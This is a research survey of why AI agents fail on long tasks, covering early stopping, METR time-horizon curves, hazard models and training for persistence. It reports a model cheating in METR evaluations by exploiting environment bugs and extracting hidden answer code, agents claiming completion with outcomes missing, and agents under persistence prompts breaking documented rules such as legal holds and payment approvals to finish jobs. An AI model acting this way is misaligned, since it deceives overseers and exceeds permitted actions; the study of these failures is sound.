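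Both models could still call "finish" at every point where they could before. A general tendency to quit would have ended many of these runs early, so it can't explain most of Gemini's early stops.

The other two changes fit this reading. Strict passes became rarer when obstacles were removed, whereas they should have become more common if agents had been giving up at obstacles. The researchers suggest that some obstacles gave agents useful information about the case, and part of the drop may be chance. Both models did worse with less reasoning. Muse Spark mainly broke more rules, since its share of strict passes fell by 27 percentage points while its share of runs reaching all outcomes fell by only 8.5.

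Finding a route is also hard for models in simpler settings. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models on planning problems with solutions of 2 to 30 actions, about the length of most routes in the advocacy cases. The models failed most of the problems, often by choosing actions that were impossible at that point. They tended not to inspect the current state before acting, even when they could.

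The longest cases suggest that the route did more for Gemini than make the work short enough to finish before the model's usual stopping point. Gemini's standard runs averaged 46 actions. In each of two rounds with the route, it reached every outcome in all but one case, so it must have completed at least one of the two cases whose routes exceed 40 operations. Opening and closing phone calls takes extra actions, so those runs probably went well past 46.

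### What the route leaves open

The test in the first section allows no new information, but the route supplies a great deal. In the pipeline task, a route would include the step "remove the double counting", which reveals that a third fault exists. If an agent succeeds with this instruction, its success doesn't show whether it would have found the fault by itself.

The experiment therefore can't show what Gemini would have found if it had used its remaining hundred or so actions. Looking for the route is part of the task, and a more persistent agent might have found it. PaperBench forced its agents to continue, but this experiment didn't. Inkling averaged 127 actions per case and earned a strict pass in 5.7% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 62 actions and earned a strict pass in 36.9%. Long runs clearly aren't enough, but this comparison gives only a hint about the effect of persistence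 because the models also differ in skill.

An agent given the route can also tell when it has finished, which agents in *BABA-Bench* often misjudged. Agents clearly claimed in 717 closing summaries that the case was complete, but 233 of those summaries came from runs with outcomes missing. Some of those agents might have found the way without being given the route if they had known that something was missing.

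The experiment lacks a control in which the agent gets a checklist of the required outcomes but not the route. For the walker case, the checklist would have nine items, including a prescription on file, a supplier the insurer covers, a delivered walker and a scheduled follow-up. It would not say whom to call, in what order, or which consents to obtain. The comparison should use the share of runs that reach all outcomes, because strict passes also depend on permissions that only the route specifies. If the checklist raised Gemini's share from 38% to over 90%, Gemini's main problem would be recognizing unfinished work, whereas if the share stayed near 38%, the problem would be finding the route.

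In the walker case, the brief already told the agent not to stop after starting a request, to make sure a usable walker arrived, and to schedule a follow-up. All 42 standard runs still fell short, so telling the agent much of the goal was not enough in this case.

The result also comes from only two models, neither among the strongest tested. Claude Opus 5 reached all outcomes in 82% of its standard runs, so it left far fewer incomplete runs that a route could help complete. The cases come from a single advocacy platform, and the researchers describe them as a challenge set, not a representative sample.

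### Checklists and feedback in other tasks

The experiment with evidence-carrying termination in *When May an Agent Stop?* comes closest to testing a checklist alone. Premature stops disappeared, but completions rose only from 92 to 97 of 132 runs, and half of the 132 began with the work already finished. Cai and colleagues instructed agents to keep a checklist during long searches, but this had no effect on completions.

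Some agents do seem to need a clearer definition of "done". In *DeployBench* (2026), agents had to get the software from research papers running, and they ended 102 of the 181 failed runs themselves. They reported success in 60 of these. Three of the models accounted for 32 of those 60 runs, and in all 32 the agent made a serious check before stopping, but the check was too weak, tested the wrong thing or missed a requirement. A checklist might well have helped. In a different 32 of the 102 runs, the agent reported only partial success and stopped anyway. Those agents already knew that work remained, so they would have learned less from a checklist.

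Researchers can use programming tasks to compare telling agents what to do with telling them what is wrong. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks that take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average. In one condition, people gave the agents a plan that contained no code. In another, the agents got no plan but saw their test results after each attempt and could try again, for up to three rounds.

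| Help supplied | GPT-5.3-Codex: passed | Minutes | Claude Opus 4.6: passed | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 8.8 | 16.7% | 17.6 |
| Test results and further attempts | 40.0% | 26.7 | 55.0% | 43.8 |
| Human plan | 41.7% | 10.7 | 58.3% | 15.4 |
| Human plan and advice during the run | 50.0% | 22.4 | 61.7% | 35.4 |

With the plan, Claude passed more than three times as many tasks in slightly less time, so the plan did not work by making the agent persist. But agents given test results did almost as well, and with only 20 tasks the small gap means little. Once these agents knew what had failed, they could often find a solution themselves, though it took them much longer. That weakens the inference from the advocacy cases, where learning what was missing might also have been enough. The comparison is imperfect because the agents with test results also got extra attempts.

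Having a plan can also affect when an agent stops. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (*From Plan to Action*, 2026) studied 21,120 attempts to fix software bugs by agents running on four models. The standard prompt told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and check the fix. Removing this plan lowered every model's success rate. Without it, two DeepSeek models took fewer actions and largely skipped reproducing the bug or checking the fix. An observer could easily mistake this for impatience. When the researchers removed only the checking step, GPT-5 mini did much worse, because checking had kept it from submitting bad fixes too soon.

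These agents had to know how to do each step, and general procedures can supply some of that knowledge. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents written guidance for a class of problems, without solutions to the particular task. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. When three of these agents first wrote their own guidance, they did worse than with none. *Skill∞* (2026) found a similar pattern on the same benchmark, with pass rates of 45.5% without guidance, 56.4% with human guidance and 42.9% with the agent's own. Writing guidance first did not make up for what the agents didn't know, although some of them also failed to use the guidance they had written.

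General procedures don't always help much. In *When Skills Don't Help* (2026), they raised success on 15 security challenges by only 6.6 percentage points, or three runs out of 45. Agents in the advocacy cases had access to 15 general guides and read the one on consent in 76% of runs, but they still often broke the consent rules. The guides also couldn't specify whom to call in a particular case.

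### Why some agents fail with a plan in hand

Other agents have failed even with good plans. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, gave three small models human-checked plans for tasks on live websites. The models succeeded in only 17% to 36% of tasks. The plans averaged three subgoals and took about seven actions, far fewer than most of the advocacy routes, so length can't explain why these agents did worse.

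The web plans left more for the agent to work out than an advocacy route, which lists each operation. A subgoal such as limiting a search to Audi cars from certain years doesn't specify which button to press, so in that respect the plans were closer to checklists than to routes. When the researchers let the agents revise their plans after exploring a site, success improved substantially, even though the new plans looked less like the human ones.

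Feedback also differed. The advocacy simulation returns a clear result for each operation and keeps a record of progress. On the websites, 34% of the actions by GPT-5 nano, the best of the three models, changed nothing on the page, and 32% of the addresses it tried to open directly did not exist. Stronger models would probably make fewer such mistakes, so the contrast may be partly due to the models.

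Record-keeping probably matters too. The models in Sinha and colleagues' adding test often made an error within 15 turns, about the length of a typical advocacy route, but they had to keep the running total themselves. Much longer tasks without an outside record are harder still. In *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), models played 25 text adventure games for up to 500 steps each. Official hint booklets raised GPT-5's average progress from 37.8% to 70.0%, but most models still failed to finish most of the games. The hints were often cryptic, so the models still had to solve some of the puzzles. But in one game, most models couldn't get back down a cliff they had climbed, although they only had to reverse moves already in their context.

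Keeping the plan in view can reduce such failures. Liu and colleagues found that repeating the plan every five steps made all four models succeed more often. A harness can also control how the agent carries out its plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), a harness suited to the type of plan raised success from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks, but only from 36% to 44% on real software bugs. Holding the agent to a plan may have helped less with bugs because fixing them brings more surprises.

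A fixed plan can even cause an agent to stall. *AgentWorld* (2026) gave teams of agents a human-written plan but no way to communicate. When one of the plan's assumptions failed, agents could get stuck waiting for a teammate to complete a step, because they couldn't check on the teammate or change the plan. Agents without a plan acted on what they saw.

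## What time-horizon measurements can say about the cause

Each of the experiments so far covers one set of tasks and a few models. METR's time-horizon data are much broader, with tens of thousands of runs on tasks that take a person anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. Several researchers have tried to infer from these data why agents fail on long tasks. This is difficult because METR scores a run as a failure whether the agent quit or made a mistake that spoiled it.

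### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times its paid professionals took to complete it. A single very slow attempt raises this mean less than it would raise an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an estimate. It then has an agent attempt each task, usually six times, and counts every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with partial scores, it sets a pass mark based on human performance.

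Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to these results, in which the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

T is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when t = T. The exponent b determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, with each doubling of task length dividing the odds of success by 2^b. At the 80% horizon, (t/T)^b must equal 1/4, so t = T × (1/4)^(1/b), which is a quarter of T if b is 1. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. An agent that completes half of its two-hour tasks would therefore complete 80% of tasks that take about 20 to 30 minutes.

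A horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. That measure of difficulty depends on which people METR times. On one problem in METR's own code, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a hired contractor needed 81.

The published time horizons do not reflect some early stops. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first tries a model on separate practice tasks, chooses a harness and adjusts it to deal with spurious failures. Each horizon therefore describes a model in a harness that METR has tuned, and the same model might have a shorter horizon in another harness.

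### Recent values

METR's page lists GPT-5's 50% horizon as about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released about half a year later, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task set has few very long tasks and that more of their human completion times are guesses. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

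Shorter horizons were uncertain too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving. METR replaced it with a larger set of 228 tasks in January 2026. METR (2026) says the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were wide. In one independent recalculation, GPT-5's horizon was 121 minutes on the old tasks and 241 on the new ones. The estimates also depend on the fitting method. In a March research note, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the method lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

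METR updated its measurements again in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

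### When conduct decides the number

A model's conduct can change its horizon more than any of these choices. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these runs:

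| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Each way of handling the cheating runs is a guess about how the model would have done within the rules. Counting them as failures assumes it would always have failed, and counting them as successes assumes it would always have succeeded. Leaving them out assumes it would have done about as well as in its honest runs, but also removes all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. The model may have cheated mainly where it could not find a proper solution, in which case the lowest figure is closest to its ability. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

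METR also believes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the measured horizon could change by a large factor with no change in skill. Early stopping can have a similar effect, but it only shortens the horizon. METR doesn't publish a second figure that shows by how much.

### A constant chance of failing

The shape of the curve might still hold a clue to the cause. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying. Minutes here are minutes of human working time. If the hazard rate is h per minute, the chance of completing a task of length t is

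S(t) = exp(−ht)

The 50% horizon is then ln 2 / h, which is the agent's half-life. The 80% horizon is ln(1/0.8) / h, so it should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Toby Ord used, the two horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. He considered this close enough to the prediction, given how noisy the data are. His curves fitted about as well as METR's with one adjustable number instead of two, although he did not run a formal statistical comparison.

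Ord inferred from the fit that long tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. This is the competence view's compounding formula, with minutes in place of steps. He called the evidence indirect, and METR's tasks are another reason for caution. Kwa and colleagues note that very few of them penalize a single mistake, and the exception they name is submitting an answer too early. An agent can still fail because of an error it never notices. But ending the run is one of the few single actions an agent cannot recover from on these tasks, so a steady rate of premature submissions would fit Ord's curve just as well.

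### Two causes, one curve

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 60 minutes and can fail in two independent ways, by quitting or by making a fatal error. If quitting has a constant hazard rate q and fatal errors have a constant hazard rate e, the chance of avoiding both for t minutes is exp(−qt) × exp(−et) = exp(−(q + e)t). The success rate depends only on the sum q + e, which for this agent must be ln 2 / 60, or about 1.2% per minute. Any division of that sum between q and e gives exactly the same success rates.

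| | Quitting is half the hazard | Quitting is a tenth of the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Success on two-hour tasks | 25% | 25% |
| 50% horizon if the agent never quits | 120 minutes | 67 minutes |
| Success on two-hour tasks if it never quits | 50% | 29% |

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon in every case, so the ratio doesn't help distinguish quitting from errors either. Records of how the runs ended would help. In this example, quitting would account for half of the failed runs in the first column and a tenth in the second. But this works only because quitting and errors are independent here. If the agent quits only after making a fatal error, preventing it from quitting leaves the horizon at 60 minutes, however many runs end in quitting.

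If the rate of quitting, q, stays fixed while errors become rarer, the horizon can never exceed ln 2 / q. The horizon grew from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which under Ord's model means that the total hazard fell by about 92%. Quitting could therefore have made up at most 8% of the older model's hazard, unless the newer model also quits less often per minute of human work. The limit is 19% if we use the lowest value in the confidence interval for Opus 4.6. These figures are rough because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements. They suggest that a large, unchanging habit of quitting is not what has been holding these models back, but they don't show whether the habit was always small or training reduced it.

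### Does the hazard fall as a task goes on?

Ord said that departures from a constant hazard might reveal what agents do wrong or right, and in January 2026 Hamilton (2026) looked for them. In a blog post, he fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which statisticians use for risks that change with time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The number s sets the overall scale, and k sets whether the hazard rises or falls over time. If k = 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so something that has survived the start is likely to last.

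Hamilton found k below 1 for every model and for METR's human testers. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for the humans. Bigger and better models had a lower overall hazard but no clear difference in k. He concluded that agents do not get worse as they go by accumulating errors, and that humans may be better at correcting their errors. Kwa and colleagues' earlier numbers are consistent with his range. Their 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which implies a k between about 0.63 and 0.82.

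In February, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the result and withdrew his earlier hypothesis. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every single model. The revision matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon, as the Weibull formula shows:

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
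|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A lower k is therefore an advantage on very long tasks and a disadvantage on short ones. However, the Weibull curve fits the data no better than METR's logistic curve. Hamilton compared the two on 14 language models, and each fitted better for seven. The curves nearly agree between 20% and 80% success but differ widely outside that range. According to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve does, and the data can't show which is right.

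If the hazard falls during a task, the agent is most likely to fail near the beginning. Either explanation could account for this, since an agent might fail early because it lacks the skill to understand the task or because it stops too soon and submits a partial answer. But the hazard may not fall during a task at all, because a curve that combines many tasks can decline even if the hazard never falls within any one of them.

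Suppose half of the tasks are hard for the agent, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours. The hazard is constant within each task. Among one-hour tasks, the agent completes 6% of the hard ones and 84% of the easy ones, or 45% overall. Among two-hour tasks, it completes almost none of the hard ones and 71% of the easy ones, or about 36% overall. The success rate drops by 55 percentage points over the first hour of task length and by only 10 over the second. The decline slows because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at one hour, not because it becomes more reliable as it works. Ord described this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

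Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any curve of METR's form with b of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. More generally, if tasks differ in difficulty and each follows a Weibull curve, the k within tasks can be any number at or above the k fitted to the whole set. A fitted k of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises steeply within each task. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, but the fitted k was 0.53.

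Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how the two are related. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A bend in the success curve may reflect this uneven scale rather than a change in how the agent behaves.

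### What repeated runs add

METR runs each agent several times on each task, but the curve doesn't show how often those runs agree. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an independent 50% chance of success on every run, six runs would all end the same way on only about 3% of tasks. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found unanimous results for 83% of the combinations of model and task, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

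Consistent failure on the same task counts against a simple version of the dispositional view, in which the agent may quit at any moment for no particular reason. Such an agent would usually complete a task on some attempts and not on others. Consistent failure suggests that something about the task is responsible. The agent may lack a skill the task requires, or the task may have a feature that makes the agent stop every time, such as a step that seems to need approval. Kwa and colleagues found that different models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. This favours skill over the quirks of one model as the explanation, but part of the correlation arises because all models do worse on longer tasks.

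Zhao uses the agreement between runs to estimate how the hazard changes within a task. Suppose one run on a task of difficulty Z succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). The probability that two independent runs both succeed is the square of that, exp(−2Z(t/s)^k). The factor of 2 is equivalent to making the task 2^(1/k) times longer. This is true for every Z, so for any mixture of difficulties, the curve for two successes is the ordinary curve shifted by that factor.

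If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a constant hazard (k = 1), two runs both succeed half the time on 60-minute tasks. That length is 30 minutes if the hazard falls within tasks (k = 0.5) and 85 minutes if it rises (k = 2). When the curve for success on both runs is close to the curve for a single run, the runs mostly agree, which means that tasks differ greatly in difficulty. In that case, success on individual tasks must fall sharply with length, even though the overall decline is gentle.

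Zhao applied this to both of METR's public data sets and found no evidence that the hazard falls for any model. In the older data, the estimates of k for the five best models were between about 2.3 and 4.1, and each 95% confidence interval excluded a constant hazard. For GPT-5, the horizon for two successes was only about a fifth shorter than the ordinary one, whereas a constant hazard would have halved it. These figures are based only on comparisons between runs from different batches, because runs launched together might share a technical fault that makes them agree.

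The newer data are less clear. In the comparison of all pairs of runs, nine of the ten best models again showed a rising hazard. Only five had enough runs in different batches for the stricter comparison, and three of those five showed it. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people, none of the ten showed a rising hazard.

The conclusion also depends on assumptions that METR's data can't verify:

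- Runs of the same task must be independent once one allows for its difficulty. Anything that makes runs agree for another reason makes the hazard seem to rise.
- The spread of difficulties must be the same for short and long tasks.
- The choice of which tasks to run more often must not depend on their difficulty in a way that varies with length.
- The overall success curve must have the shape METR assumes.
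- A task that takes a person an hour must behave like the first hour of a longer task.

The last assumption matters most, because METR never observes the same task at two lengths. Without it, a k above 1 means only that difficulty grows faster than human time, so that a four-hour task exposes the agent to more than twice the total hazard of a two-hour one. Errors in the human times could also distort the estimate, though random errors would tend to hide a rising hazard.

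If the hazard does rise within a task, compounding errors may be the reason, as Zhao mentions, and that would support the competence view. But the hazard would also rise if an agent became more inclined to stop as its context filled. To observe the change directly, Zhao suggests testing agents repeatedly on shortened versions of one task and inserting errors to see how they respond. The pipeline, for example, could have versions with one, two and three faults. The test would also need to record who ended each run, since a rising hazard of quitting and a rising hazard of error look the same in the scores.

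### The comparison with people

People's failures in METR's data also mix skill with willingness, which makes human results an imperfect standard for judging agents. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. Kwa and colleagues paid participants for up to eight hours per task and so expected a human horizon of around eight hours, but the calculation they use for models gave only about 1.5 hours. They think this is artificially low, partly because the pay encouraged some people to give up early. Others lacked the right expertise or gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted.

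Giving up can also explain some of the difference in shape between the human and AI curves. Ord noted in 2025 that people succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, or that combining people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

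Quitting could also lower the fitted k for people. Suppose, as another invented example, that people abandon 43% of tasks almost at once, and that those who continue have a constant hazard of failure with a half-life of eight hours. Overall, people would succeed 50% of the time at 1.5 hours and 20% at 12 hours, close to what Ord described, even though their reliability doesn't improve as they work. Real quitting was less uniform, since people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at tasks that take under a minute. But early abandonment of the longer tasks would still lower k, so a human value of 0.37 is weak evidence that people recover from errors better than agents do.

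METR excludes failed attempts from its human task times, so a person who left after ten minutes isn't counted as having needed ten minutes. But on hard tasks, only the quicker or more skilled people may finish, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

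## What more persistent models gain and what they risk

Developers can't tell from METR's success rates how much of an agent's failure comes from quitting, but they can make the agent more persistent and see what changes. They can either train the model to persist or add instructions and reminders to the harness. Both methods have raised success on some tasks, but they have also kept agents working when they should have stopped.

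### Training on longer examples

Developers often train an agent to imitate records of a stronger model's runs. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, tested how much of each record to use. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 59,000 completed runs in which DeepSeek-V3.2 worked at a command line. Four versions of the training data included the first 4,096, 8,192, 12,288 or 16,384 tokens of each run. These limits applied only to the training data, not to how long the trained models could work. Each trained model then attempted every task in the first version of Terminal-Bench eight times.

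| Teacher run kept | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved at least 6 times in 8 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 78 | 24 | 4 | 10 hours |
| 8K | 97 | 25 | 8 | 22 hours |
| 12K | 111 | 29 | 9 | 35 hours |
| 16K | 110 | 26 | 9 | 51 hours |

Dang and colleagues conclude that the 4K model gave up too soon, the 12K model persisted productively and the 16K model persisted too long. The total number of successes hardly changed between the 12K and 16K models, because the 16K model gained 18 on eleven tasks and lost 19 on thirteen others.

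The gains were mostly on tasks that need a long recovery. In one task, the agent had to get an old Fortran program to build. The build always fails at first, so every success involves a repair. In eight attempts each, the 4K model succeeded twice, the 8K and 12K models three times, and the 16K model seven times. The 16K model also took fewer turns than the 8K model (an average of 12.9 versus 15.5), so it seems to have chosen better repairs rather than trying more of them.

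Persistence could also spoil work that was already good. On a task that required a program to collect data from a website, the 8K model succeeded in all eight runs and the 16K model in only five. In its failed runs, the 16K model often had a working program, found a minor formatting problem, and then either corrected it over and over or introduced an error that broke the program. On a task in the text editor Vim, the 8K model succeeded in five of eight runs and the 16K model in three, while the average run grew from 13 turns to 23.

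The Vim result is weak evidence on its own. Dang and colleagues treat a difference of one or two successes on a single task as noise, and the 12K model solved the Vim task only once. The 4K model, which supposedly quit too soon, averaged 28 turns on that task. Repairing a software version conflict, which the 16K model always managed, gives a clearer sign of wasted effort. The 16K model took 17.5 turns on average, while a model trained in two stages was just as reliable and took 9.9.

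The two-stage method first trained a model on the 8K data, then on selected longer runs. The best version had 126 successes, compared with 110 for ordinary 16K training. Using all the eligible long runs in the second stage gave 123, so selecting the runs mattered less than training in stages. The staged models also had extra passes over the long runs, which may explain part of their advantage. Either way, training on long runs does not have to make an agent worse at shorter tasks.

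### Will, skill or both

Longer examples could have made the models more persistent, more skilled, or both. In the 4K data, every longer teacher run is cut off before it ends, so the model trains only on endings from short runs and might learn to finish early. But the cut also removes much of what the teacher did after something went wrong, which leaves the model fewer recoveries to imitate. Forcing the 4K model to continue would help separate the two effects, because a model that lacked only persistence should then catch up.

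Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of length more directly in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML. They built tasks that had the same rules and required the same kind of reasoning, and varied only the number of actions needed. Greater length alone made training unstable. The agent had more chances to make mistakes, and it was harder to work out which actions had led to success or failure.

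Under the compounding formula, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task about once in 8 attempts, but a 100-step task only about once in 38,000. If it earns a reward only when every step is right, it almost never gets a reward to learn from on the longer task. *h1* (2025) proves for a simplified model that the training data needed in this situation grows exponentially with task length, and that starting with short tasks avoids this growth.

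Kim and colleagues shortened the tasks during training by letting the agent use actions that bundled several steps together and by dividing the goal into subgoals. Both methods made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer ones without further training.

That result supports the skill explanation, because the agents completed longer tasks without being trained to work that long. But a Sudoku grid with empty squares is plainly unfinished, so an agent is less likely to stop early on a puzzle than on a software repair. The longer puzzles also required no new skill, only more uses of the same one.

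Training on short tasks may not prepare a model for longer ones that involve more than repetition. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small model trained on four-step tasks completed all of those, but only 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the 16-step tasks. Even when given a correct history of the work so far, it chose the right action only about half the time after the fourth step of the 16-step tasks, so more persistence would not have fixed the problem. Training on tasks of the target length improved the results, but the longer tasks also gave the agent more accumulated material to handle, so length may not have been the only difficulty.

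Giving an agent more turns during training helps only if it can use them. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, found that a limit of 75 turns from the start led to long stretches of poor actions after the agent had gone wrong, so it began with a lower limit and raised it as the agent improved. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a limit of 50 turns helped on AppWorld but made training unstable and lowered scores on another benchmark.

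Developers can also reward persistence directly. *LexiHorizon* (2026) gives an agent a bonus for using its search tools, but only in runs where the answer earns some reward, so that the agent isn't rewarded for aimless searching. Even without such a bonus, training can make an agent persist unnecessarily. On Sudoku tasks that rewarded only a correct solution, one training method in *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) led the agent to take more and more unnecessary turns, while another kept it close to the shortest solution.

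Wang and colleagues, who built the HORIZON tasks, argue that training on longer runs is unlikely to fix the root causes of long-task failure. That seems too pessimistic for small models, since Dang and colleagues' model went from 78 successes to 111 with longer training examples. *KLong* (2026) also reports large gains on very long tasks after training with progressively longer time limits. Training on long work seems to add both persistence and skill, and the persistence helps only to the extent that the model has the skill to keep making progress.

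### Persistence when the task breaks a rule

When persistence comes from the harness, researchers can switch it on and off without changing the model. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told agents to finish the task. Whenever an agent tried to stop before meeting the goal, the harness prompted it to continue, up to six times.

With reminders, the share of runs with a valid solution on ten hard optimization problems rose from 60.0% to 78.9%, and the average number of tool calls rose from 12.8 to 32.5. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to more checking rather than better search. Solutions stopped improving after the fourth reminder.

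The same treatment caused harm on three office tasks that agents could not complete without breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent had to bring a store of records under its size limit, but deleting everything it was allowed to delete was not enough, and the remaining records were under a legal hold. The agent could always stop and report the problem. Across four models, the added persistence raised the share of runs with a violation from 29.2% to 58.3%. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the share rose from 0% to 27.1%.

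Lee and colleagues then added a simulated user who replied at intervals during the work. The results for the three open models were as follows.

| Condition | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| No added persistence, no user | 38.9% |
| Added persistence, no user | 68.8% |
| Added persistence, user expresses trust and delegates | 65.3% |
| Added persistence, user says to continue | 48.6% |
| Added persistence, user is silent | 47.2% |
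| Added persistence, user asks the agent to justify each step | 41.7% |

The questioning user brought violations back to about their original level without lowering performance on the optimization problems. The questions account for only part of the drop, because violations also fell to 47.2% when the user said nothing. Runs with a user had extra pauses and required the agent to ask for approval before its first change, which may have helped even without the questions. The questioning and trusting users had the same pauses, so the difference of almost 24 percentage points between their violation rates comes from what the user said.

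Few people will question an agent throughout a long job, so the researchers also told agents to keep a written record of the basis for each decision. With no user present, this reduced rule violations from 51.4% to 35.4% in the models they tested. One of those models kept the record in every run but broke the rules as often as it did without one.

### Unfinished-Bench

Three tasks are a narrow basis for a general claim, but the same team followed them with a much larger test, *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). It has 97 scenarios in seven simulated organizations, including a hospital system, a university and a payments company. A user gives the agent an ordinary job and leaves. The agent can't finish the job without touching one item that is off limits, such as a payment that lacks an approval. Nobody is available to grant permission, so the agent can follow the rule only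 by leaving the job unfinished.

Each scenario has three versions. In one, the user states the rule in the instructions. In another, the rule is in an internal document that the task points to, and the work tools show which items it covers. The third has no rule and permits the action, to distinguish agents that respect rules from those that are merely timid. The researchers ran twelve open models with and without added persistence, for 13,968 runs including control experiments. Code checked what the agent had changed to determine whether it had broken the rule.

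Persistence raised the violation rate from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user stated the rule and from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in a document. In 98.3% of the violations with persistence where the rule was in a document, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 such runs that a language model examined, the agent had written the rule down before it acted, so ignorance of the rule does not explain the increase. In the examined violations, the agents most often cited the user's goal as their justification.

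Half of the runs that broke a rule only under persistence did so before any reminder arrived, so an instruction at the start was often enough to cause a violation. The reminders mattered because they told the agent to continue. When the harness gave an agent another turn without telling it to continue, violations did not change significantly in 23 of 24 comparisons.

Six of the models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of runs even without added persistence, while the other six did so in at most 6.2%. GLM 5.3's rate rose only from 0.5% to 1.0% with added persistence, yet it took the permitted action in 94% of the scenarios without a rule. An agent can therefore be persistent and still respect a limit, although persistence made violations more common in most of these models. It also raised the typical number of tool calls from 22 to 41 and more than tripled the amount of text the model had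 to read.

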